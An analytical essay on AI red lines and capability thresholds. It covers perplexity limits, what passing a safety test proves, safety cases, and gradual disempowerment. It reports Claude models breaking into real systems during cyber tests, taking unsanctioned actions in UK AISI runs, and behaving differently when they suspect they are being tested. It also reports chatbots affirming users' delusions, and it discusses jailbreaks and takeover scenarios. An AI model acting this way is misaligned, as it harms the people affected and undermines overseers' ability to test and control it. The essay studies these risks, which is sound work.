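To measure a model's perplexity, researchers take text the model hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of those probabilities. If the average is one half, the perplexity is 2, and the model is about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the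 first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. In natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of roughly 2.

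Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers should show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Such a limit is a capability threshold, not a red line in the strict sense. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

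Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measurements but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for doing them well. A limit on loss would miss reinforcement learning in roughly the way a count of launchers missed MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile.

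Kaplan's figures, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), show how large the gap between loss and ability can be. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

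Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Finally, he worries that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI proposes a speed limit sign for AI; Anthropic replies that one metric is not enough"). In terms of the navy example, Kaplan thinks d is greater than 1. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but much of this argument rests on OpenAI's own data.

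As with warheads, the shift to later stages of training began before anyone proposed a limit on pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on it would restrict more now than it would have in 2024.

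Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue despite the limit. It compares 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. About 52% of the progress would therefore have continued under a fixed limit, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models.

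The models in that comparison came from developers who faced no limit. Under a limit, companies would move money and researchers from pretraining to whatever was still unrestricted, and the share would probably be higher than 52%. But reinforcement learning may eventually need a better pretrained model to work on, and nobody knows at what point. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

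They still support the proposal. They think the gap makes it incomplete, but that it would be harmful only if it displaced other measures. They think having any real standard, to which companies could later add limits on other kinds of training, most likely outweighs that risk, but they offer no evidence for this judgement on the displacement claim. The history of weapons treaties gives them some support, since the London conference capped cruisers and START capped warheads. But the cruiser limits took eight years and the warhead limits almost twenty, and AI companies release new models every few months.

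Larsen and his co-authors also worry about progress that a company makes but doesn't use. Under a limit, a company's researchers could keep finding better ways to train models and set them aside. The company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or if it decided to cheat. The warheads that New START left in storage present the same danger. Larsen and his co-authors suggest limiting research on pretraining methods too, although ideas would be much harder for inspectors to count than warheads.

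Alongside loss, Kaplan would rather track a score for what a model can do after all its training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would measure the danger more directly than loss does, as counting warheads did compared with counting launchers, but they would be harder for outsiders to check. The SALT negotiators had settled for counting launchers largely because satellites could photograph silos but not see inside missiles. START could limit warheads because each government agreed to let the other's inspectors look under the nose cones. Kaplan similarly proposes having independent auditors work inside AI companies.

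## What staying below a red line shows about safety

A developer whose system has stayed below a red line can cite that as evidence of safety. How strong the evidence is depends mostly on how often a dangerous system would also have stayed below the line.

Suppose regulators test 1,000 AI systems for a banned ability, such as copying themselves without authorisation, and 100 of them (10%) have it. The test catches 80 of these dangerous systems and misses 20. It also wrongly fails 5% of the 900 safe systems, so 855 safe systems pass. Of the 875 systems that pass, 20 are dangerous, or 2.3%. If the test caught only 30 of the dangerous systems, 70 would pass along with the 855 safe ones, and 7.6% of the systems that passed would be dangerous. That is not much lower than the 10% before testing, but developers would hold the same certificate as under the better test.

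By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after a pass equal the odds before it, multiplied by the share of dangerous systems that pass and divided by the share of safe systems that pass. With the better test, the odds fall from one dangerous system for every 9 safe ones to roughly one for every 43. False alarms hardly affect this result. If the test failed 20% of the safe systems instead of 5%, the chance of danger after a pass would rise only from about 2.3% to 2.7%. Nobody knows the true percentages for AI, but a regulator who wants a pass to be good evidence of safety should worry mainly about the dangerous systems that the test misses.

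These figures cover only the ability named in the ban. Suppose each system also has an independent 5% chance of some other hazard, such as giving patients harmful medical advice. A system that passed the better test then has about a 92.8% chance (0.977 × 0.95) of being free of both hazards. Its chance of having at least one is about 7.2%, compared with 2.3% for self-replication alone. Most of that risk comes from outside the ban, where a better self-replication test cannot reduce it.

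A pass is even weaker evidence of safety if developers tune their systems to the test. A developer whose system fails will usually retrain it and try again. In the worst case, retraining leaves the danger in place but gives the system another 20% chance of passing. After three attempts, 49 of the 100 dangerous systems will have passed, along with nearly all the safe ones, so a system that has passed has a 5.1% chance of being dangerous. After ten attempts, the chance is 9%. If retraining removed the danger, the later pass is correct, but the developer can't confirm this by running the same test again and needs a test it hasn't trained against.

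### How tests go wrong

Sometimes a system seems to have stayed below a line only because nobody noticed it crossing. Stuart Russell and his co-authors listed breaking into computer systems as a possible red line for the World Economic Forum. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

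Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed another set of transcripts from sessions with internet access, where the company found a fourth case in August. The case dated from January, so for seven months Anthropic could honestly have said that it knew of no break-in by the model involved. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

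A short test can also miss frequent misbehaviour by chance. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a test of only five runs would have a 31% chance of finding no such actions. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off and the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so the version on general release would presumably misbehave less often.

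Failures tend to change an assessment more than passes do. In the example, a system that fails the better test has a 64% chance of being dangerous, up from 10%. Anthropic made a smaller adjustment after incidents in cybersecurity tests, raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

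Tests can understate a system's abilities too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks.

Results also depend on how much computing the tester uses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. When testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who uses more computing than the tester did may find abilities that the tester never saw.

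Claude Opus 4.6 didn't complete the whole attack in any of ten runs, and Anterola and colleagues list its chance of success as below 5%. Ten runs are too few to support a figure that low, because a model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten about 11% of the time.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and that Anthropic linked this suspicion to a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic has barely estimated how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

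In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The usual fear is the reverse, that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the test shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

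If that pattern is general, awareness mostly produces false alarms, which barely reduce the value of a pass. However, Hsu and Arnesen studied how AI agents respond to things like warnings and obstacles during long tasks. A model that hid a dangerous ability would be a different problem, because more dangerous systems would pass.

Even an accurate result can go out of date. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations 23 September, nearly seven weeks before it published them. A developer may keep training a model after outsiders have tested it, and customers may connect it to tools the testers didn't use. If the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

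A product may also stay below a red line only because of safeguards around its model, which could later fail. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with extra safeguards against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos. If Mythos crossed a red line on hacking and Fable didn't, the safeguards would be the only reason Fable was allowed and Mythos was banned.

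Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts to get banned help. A regulator who makes 100 random attempts has a 90% chance of finding no failure, but someone who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers do better than random attempts because they look for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around the safeguards, and share the ones that work. For this reason, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the article on the OECD's site, argues that statistical testing isn't enough and that a system must hold up against essentially anything a person might type.

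### Concrete lines and the dangers behind them

To test a system, somebody has to define the worry in measurable terms. The OECD article gives the example of a ban on AI that seeks power. It is unclear whether a persuasive answer or an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task would count. The article suggests banning any action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but someone would still have to decide how much is substantial. A ban on self-replication is easier to define because copying is an identifiable act.

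The article's general method is to mark out definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable behaviour, then use cases to narrow the grey area between them. This makes the line clearer, but it can still be in the wrong place.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some objected that a red line tracks the risk less closely as it becomes more concrete, which the paper calls the specification problem. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the worry fairly well, but nobody knows how to measure it. A benchmark score is easy to measure, but a model could pass the threshold without being able to improve itself, or gain that ability while still below it.

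The clearest statement of the problem came from one interviewee, a forecaster at a nonprofit, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. But the argument is a logical one and doesn't depend on how many researchers share it. Almost all of the interviewees favoured transparency measures such as mandatory reporting, which makes sense if staying below a red line reveals little about safety. A company's actual scores give regulators more information than a report that it is below the line, and regulators can reinterpret the scores if they later decide that the line was in the wrong place.

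Anthropic has had this problem with its threshold for AI that gives skilled teams significant help in making novel biological or chemical weapons. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 the company conceded that "many models already" give such help if the wording is read literally. It added that this reading didn't match the risk it had in mind, and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for these weapons. Anthropic may well have been right about the wording, but outsiders learn little from hearing that a developer has stayed below a line it can interpret and rewrite itself.

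Similar weaknesses affect the rest of the industry. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many companies' thresholds for hacking ability rest entirely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with little connection to real attacks. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. A network for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords) might combine how convincing a model's messages are, how many a criminal can send and how many the victims' email filters stop. Regulators could update the estimate of harm as evidence came in. The network would track the danger more closely than a single test score does, but developers would have many more inputs to dispute.

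### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to reduce this gap by starting from the harm and working back to the AI ability that could cause it. They wanted minimum thresholds that all the leading companies could share and outsiders could audit. They looked at cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the red lines campaign came up with the idea for the project.

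For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. They assume, for example, that criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords and take over accounts, and that one in ten succeeds and costs $10,000. That comes to $80 billion a year. If AI increased the number of attempts by 10% and changed nothing else, it would add $8 billion. They add up the increases across all types of attack, then adjust the total for how freely people can use the model.

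Researchers estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it, would add about $68 billion a year in harm to a worldwide total of $500 billion. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage at which a California law treats a single incident as catastrophic. To bring the added harm below that, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. They don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this.

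The inputs are much less certain than the formula. The $500 billion figure comes from an outside estimate that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other numbers themselves, including how far each kind of restricted access reduces exposure. They also left out how AI helps defenders. Nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing, where they think AI helps defenders most. Even if better defense offset all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion about public access would still hold. The conclusion about restricted access is less certain because it depends on safeguards whose effectiveness nobody has properly measured.

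The threshold Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't use the dollar figures. Under the lowest of several proposed steps, a company would need extra safeguards once its model completes the whole 32-step attack on a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview managed this in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, while no model from before 2026 had managed it. They say the threshold would stand even if their estimates of harm changed. Expected harm therefore explains why the ability matters, but the line is set where models first succeeded at a particular test, so the problem of how to specify it remains.

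The threshold is also better at proving that a model has the ability than at ruling it out. To keep a single lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success in any number of runs meets that condition. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs and staying below the line.

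Researchers have not been able to set a threshold for biological weapons, even though the leading companies describe the lower level of danger in similar terms. An attacker has to succeed at every stage from planning to release, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge relevant to the early stages. Models do very well on some of these tests, but this adds little to the overall danger if the later, more physical stages remain very hard. Setting a threshold would require expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. These estimates would be hard to check because there is almost no record of sophisticated modern attacks to compare them with. A company that says its model is below the biological threshold is therefore referring to a line that nobody has yet tied to a measured level of danger.

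For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues gave up on estimating harm and used the speed of progress instead. A company would cross the line if AI made its progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They measured progress with an index that combines many tests of ability. Mythos Preview scored 161 on it, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 on the earlier trend. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well below the limit of five.

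However, a company could stay below this line while making far more progress than the line was meant to catch. Three months at five times the trend produces 15 months' worth of ordinary progress, or 12 months more than usual. A company that progressed at 2.7 times the trend for a year would gain about 20 extra months without crossing the line. The measure also covers only past progress. The jump to Mythos Preview happened before the model could help with research, so progress may be faster once researchers start using it. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they intended a minimum that every company could agree to.

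### Putting the burden of proof on developers

Supporters of red lines have a good reply to much of this: they want developers to prove before release that a system will not cross the line, and to keep it off the market if they can't. A regulator's test that found nothing would not be enough to declare the system safe. The OECD article argues that fines and liability can't be relied on to prevent an irreversible loss of human control, because they take effect only afterwards.

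The developer would make this argument in a safety case. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which Russell and his co-authors use, the case has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". They regard formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program has a certain property, as the gold standard for software. They would also add safeguards to prevent a breach if the safety case is wrong, and would monitor the system after release.

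Switching the burden of proof makes compliance much stronger evidence that a system lacks the banned ability. Suppose regulators are so demanding that they approve only 1 of the 100 dangerous systems and 540 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that an approved system has the banned ability falls from 2.3% under the better test to about 0.2%. But the other 360 safe systems stay off the market, at least until their developers can produce better evidence.

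A result well below a red line is stronger evidence of safety than one just below it. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's scores on biological protocols. Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores to 1.97 times the comparison level, just under the threshold of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance. The results had no confidence intervals. If the standard error was 0.2, the chance that the true figure was above 2.0 would be about 44%. With the same standard error, a regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the true figure was below 2.0 would have to reject any result above about 1.67, and Claude Opus 4.5 would be well over that limit.

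Russell and his co-authors hope that the burden of proof will also improve the systems. They want compliance to be hard enough that a developer can't achieve it with a simple filter on the model's output. A developer that had to give high-confidence guarantees would need to understand how its system works, and would have a reason to design it for safety from the start. That would make the system's behaviour more predictable in general. If this is right, a red line on self-replication could also reduce other dangers.

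The OECD article compares this with nuclear power, where a company must show an extraordinarily low chance of failure before it may operate a plant. Regulators don't lower the standard for a company that hasn't worked out how to meet it. But nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 divided a meltdown into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that nobody can list the failures of a general-purpose AI system in this way, because it can do so many things in so many settings.

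The OECD article, which supports red lines, concludes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will not cross a given line, partly because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough. It expects that closer analysis would often show that the models do cross it, since they learn by imitating people, and concludes that developers may have to invent new kinds of system. A government that required such proof would have to keep today's leading models off the market, or at least those that might cross a line. Otherwise it would have to accept weaker evidence, and compliance would again show about as much about safety as a pass in the first example.

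Anthropic's *Risk Report* is an example of what developers can offer now. Its argument about misaligned models includes the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the company has considered enough of the possible threats. It also lists limitations, including that models may suspect they are being tested more often than the company believes. This is far more informative than a pass, but much of it rests on judgements such as "somewhat unlikely", which fall well short of the guarantees that Russell and his co-authors have in mind.

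The strength of a safety case depends partly on how many claims must all be true. If it needs five independent claims and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Backup safeguards make the case stronger, because two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time.

It also matters who checks the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company had the right to redact their review or stop its publication, though it did neither. Such a reviewer can find gaps in the reasoning but can't discover evidence that the company left out. For a safety case to give the assurance that supporters want,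 somebody independent must be able to examine the evidence and refuse permission.

### What a perfect proof would leave open

A proof that an AI system will never copy itself without authorisation has to be about a precise statement, such as that the system never sends its own weights to another computer. Even if the proof is flawless, the system could persuade an employee to send the weights without violating that statement. The developer could extend the statement to cover persuasion, but persuasion is much harder to define mathematically.

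The proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the system. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the tests were meant to run without internet access. A proof that a model couldn't reach real computers from inside one would have been useless once somebody connected the test to the internet by mistake. A proof about one version of a model also wouldn't apply to a copy that a thief had retrained.

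Even if every assumption held, the proof would cover only one ability. It would not rule out any other hazard, including harms that build up gradually as millions of people use the system. In the example, a perfect proof reduces the total chance of danger from 7.2% to 5%, because the 5% chance of another hazard remains.

Whether the stronger burden of proof is worthwhile therefore depends on how it affects the 5% chance of another hazard. If that chance stays the same, the total risk with the demanding safety case is about 5.2%. If Russell and his co-authors are right about better engineering and the work also halves the other hazards, the total drops to 2.7%. But a developer might instead divert resources from its other safety work to the safety case. If the chance of another hazard then rose to about 7%, the total would return to 7.2%. The system would be no safer, although the developer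 would have much better evidence of compliance.

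## Harms that build up without any line being crossed

Every car in a city can pass its emissions test while the air gets worse, because there are more cars each year. This pollution is a diffuse harm, meaning that it is spread over many people or sources, each accounting for only a little. It is also a cumulative harm, meaning that it grows through many small steps. A rule about single acts misses cumulative harm because no step is bad enough to ban. Diffuse harm also escapes rules about single systems, since no system causes enough of it to stand out.

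Suppose a law bans any AI system with more than a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. Developers release 1,000 systems with a 0.1% chance each, a tenth of the legal limit. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one during the year is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Reducing that to 1% would require each system's risk to be about one in 100,000, a thousandth of the legal limit.

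The systems may not be independent, since many products run on the same few models. In the extreme case, a shared flaw means that either all 1,000 systems fail together or none do. The chance of an accident in any year is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 accidents would happen at once. The average is one accident a year whether the systems fail independently or together, so a rule applied to one system at a time gives the same result in both cases.

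The same arithmetic applies to an outright ban if regulators accept some chance of a breach from each system.

A harm can also grow while the system stays the same. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a 2026 paper on AI advisers, argues that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers affect how fast this happens. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 1% of its answers. A new user who double-checks nine answers in ten accepts harmful advice without checking it about once in 1,000 answers. A year later, the same user checks only one in ten, and this happens about nine times in 1,000. A test of the chatbot's answers would find the same 1% rate both times.

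### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

The position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the best-known argument about slow harm from AI. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if humans pass them on. As AI becomes better or cheaper at these jobs, any company or ministry that keeps using people risks losing to one that switches to AI. People then have less bargaining power, and institutions have less reason to respond to them.

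Losses in one area also weaken people's defences in the others. Whoever holds economic power can influence politics and culture, and a culture produced largely by AI systems might come to favour handing more decisions to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, because keeping people alive takes resources that other uses would compete for. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, even if each one did what its developer intended.

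Hardly any step in a gradual loss of control to AI would cross a red line. Campaigners don't want to ban a company from replacing its accountants with software, or a ministry from letting AI draft its regulations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

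The same drift could happen under a ban that everyone obeys. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. Under a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, officers might reject one in five AI recommendations during exercises in the first year and none ten years later, even though a human would still formally make every decision.

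*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions interact and wear down society's ability to recover until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The paper's example is set in 2040, after AI has polluted public debate, spread surveillance, eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and made markets unstable. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't coordinate a response because each is struggling with crises and broken infrastructure at home.

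Red lines would help more here than in the first argument. The Global Call's examples include bans on releasing hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, on mass surveillance and on manipulating large populations. If those bans held, Kasirzadeh's trigger would disappear, along with some of the strain that came before it. But the lost jobs and unstable markets would remain, and on her account a modest shock is enough to make a fragile society collapse, so an ordinary recession might be sufficient.

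### Objections to the gradual scenarios

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both arguments treat technology as acting on a passive society. In both, he argues, feedback loops only make matters worse and nobody mounts serious opposition. But people normally respond to a technology they dislike by organising, passing laws or refusing to use it.

This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios unfold, although Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and discusses resistance to surveillance, which in her account prompts governments to watch people more closely. Jedlička's alternative isn't very comforting either, since he expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could set off major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. The campaign for red lines is an example of the collective action he thinks the scenarios leave out.

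A different objection is about who would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and machines and could tax whatever the AI systems earned. He finds the scenario convincing when the AI systems don't serve human interests, or when a few humans end up with most of the power. In what he admits are rough notes, he guesses that each of these is ten times more likely than everyone being disempowered while AI systems do serve human interests.

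One answer to him is that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control of it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. The example is of limited help, though, because English kings lost their power through highly visible events: a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

Davidson argues that a sudden takeover might leave no chance to respond, while a slow decline gives people time to understand and deal with the problem, possibly with AI's help. On that view, it makes sense for diplomats negotiating red lines to start with the sudden dangers. But this depends on warning signs appearing while people still have enough influence to act on them. In the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, people are losing that influence, and nobody yet knows which signs to look for.

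### Distorted beliefs and dependence on chatbots

Some present harms from chatbots are similar, and researchers have begun to count them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them.

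About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. The researchers also found users who depended on Claude for almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion, so a company that trains its models to please people has little reason to expect the problem to go away on its own.

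This is good evidence that such conversations happen, but much weaker evidence of how much harm they do. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They saw signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a likely underestimate because people seldom return to tell a chatbot what went wrong. They also studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't track how a user's dependence builds up over months.

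Severe cases are so rare that small classification errors matter. The classifier came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. If it wrongly marked 0.05% of ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076% classified as severe. Two of the researchers had also helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment, so they were already familiar with the idea. On the other hand, Anthropic's researchers were reporting unflattering results about their own company's product.

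Evidence on emotional dependence has a similar gap. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

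### The dispute over planetary boundaries

Environmental scientists have already argued about whether limits permit slow damage. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries within which humanity could operate safely, covering processes such as climate change, species loss and the flow of phosphorus into the sea. William Schlesinger, who ran the Cary Institute of Ecosystem Studies, objected in an accompanying commentary that managing by thresholds lets slow, diffuse degradation continue almost indefinitely. He wrote, in a passage Bryan Walsh quoted in *Time*, that changes in the planet's chemistry should alarm people "whether or not we cross a catastrophic threshold any time soon".

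Phosphorus is an example of what he meant. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary for phosphorus entering the oceans at about 11 million tons a year, roughly ten times the natural rate, and estimated the actual flow at about 9 million. The world was therefore within the limit, even though fertiliser running off farmland was already causing algae to spread and fish to die in many lakes.

The numbers could also look firmer than they were. The boundary for species loss was set at ten times the natural rate of extinction, and the researchers who proposed it called it "a very preliminary estimate". Legal Planet's *How useful are "planetary boundaries"?* (2009) called it "a complete shot in the dark" and complained that the researchers still presented it as a firm limit. A government that stays within such a limit may feel safer than the evidence justifies.

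The planetary boundaries framework sets each boundary at the cautious end of the uncertain range, rather than at the point where disaster strikes, to give society time to react. It also includes some processes with no known global threshold, because slow damage to them makes the whole system less resilient. This is a good answer to the worry about crossing a tipping point by surprise, but it only partly answers Schlesinger, because a stricter limit still allows some damage.

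Future Earth's *Updated planetary boundaries framework shows four of nine boundaries now crossed* reports that scientists kept the original nine processes in a 2015 revision but updated several of the numbers, including those for phosphorus. They added a stricter phosphorus limit to protect lakes and rivers, and the world was already over it. The original limit had missed slow damage, so the scientists responded by measuring the damage closer to where it occurred.

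No one has made the planetary boundaries legally binding, so they can't show whether governments would pollute right up to an enforceable limit. By 2025 the world had crossed seven of the nine. For most of them, the problem is now that people ignored the limit, whereas Schlesinger described people polluting right up to it.

### Limits on totals, indicators and assessments

A government can control harm that builds up from many sources by limiting the total. In 1990 the US Congress capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at about 8.95 million tons a year, however many plants there were. The owner of a new plant had to obtain allowances from the fixed supply. Regulators could enforce the cap because power plants had to measure their emissions continuously. But a ton of sulphur dioxide does more damage in some places than in others, so a limit on the national total can still leave some towns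 with dirty air.

Under a rule that allowed severe distortion in at most 0.1% of conversations, a chatbot with Claude's rate of 0.076% would pass. If its use grew from 100 million conversations a day to a billion, severe cases would rise from 76,000 to 760,000 a day, and it would still pass. A limit on the total, such as 100,000 cases a day, would force the company to cut the rate to 0.01% at the higher volume.

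But someone would have to divide that total among competing companies. A small, careless chatbot might also use very little of it, so regulators would probably need a limit on the rate as well. A limit on totals also permits some of the harm, so it isn't a red line. An official allowance of 100,000 delusional conversations a day could have a stronger legitimation effect than any ban, since it would explicitly approve the harm.

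Another approach is to monitor indicators and act when one passes a set level. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for the decisive dangers and a network of monitoring bodies for the accumulative ones, similar to how regulators track risk across the financial system. For example, under the international banking standards known as Basel III, regulators compare a country's total lending, as a share of its economy, with the long-term trend. If the share is more than two percentage points above the trend, regulators should consider making banks hold more capital, although they may use their own judgement.

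An automatic trigger for AI might track how often officers reject a system's recommendations, or what share of national income goes to workers. The hard part is choosing the level that triggers action, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points among the questions that still need research. The Claude study also found that signs of disempowerment became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but its data didn't show whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of people who leave feedback had changed. A government with an automatic trigger would have had to act without knowing which of these had changed.

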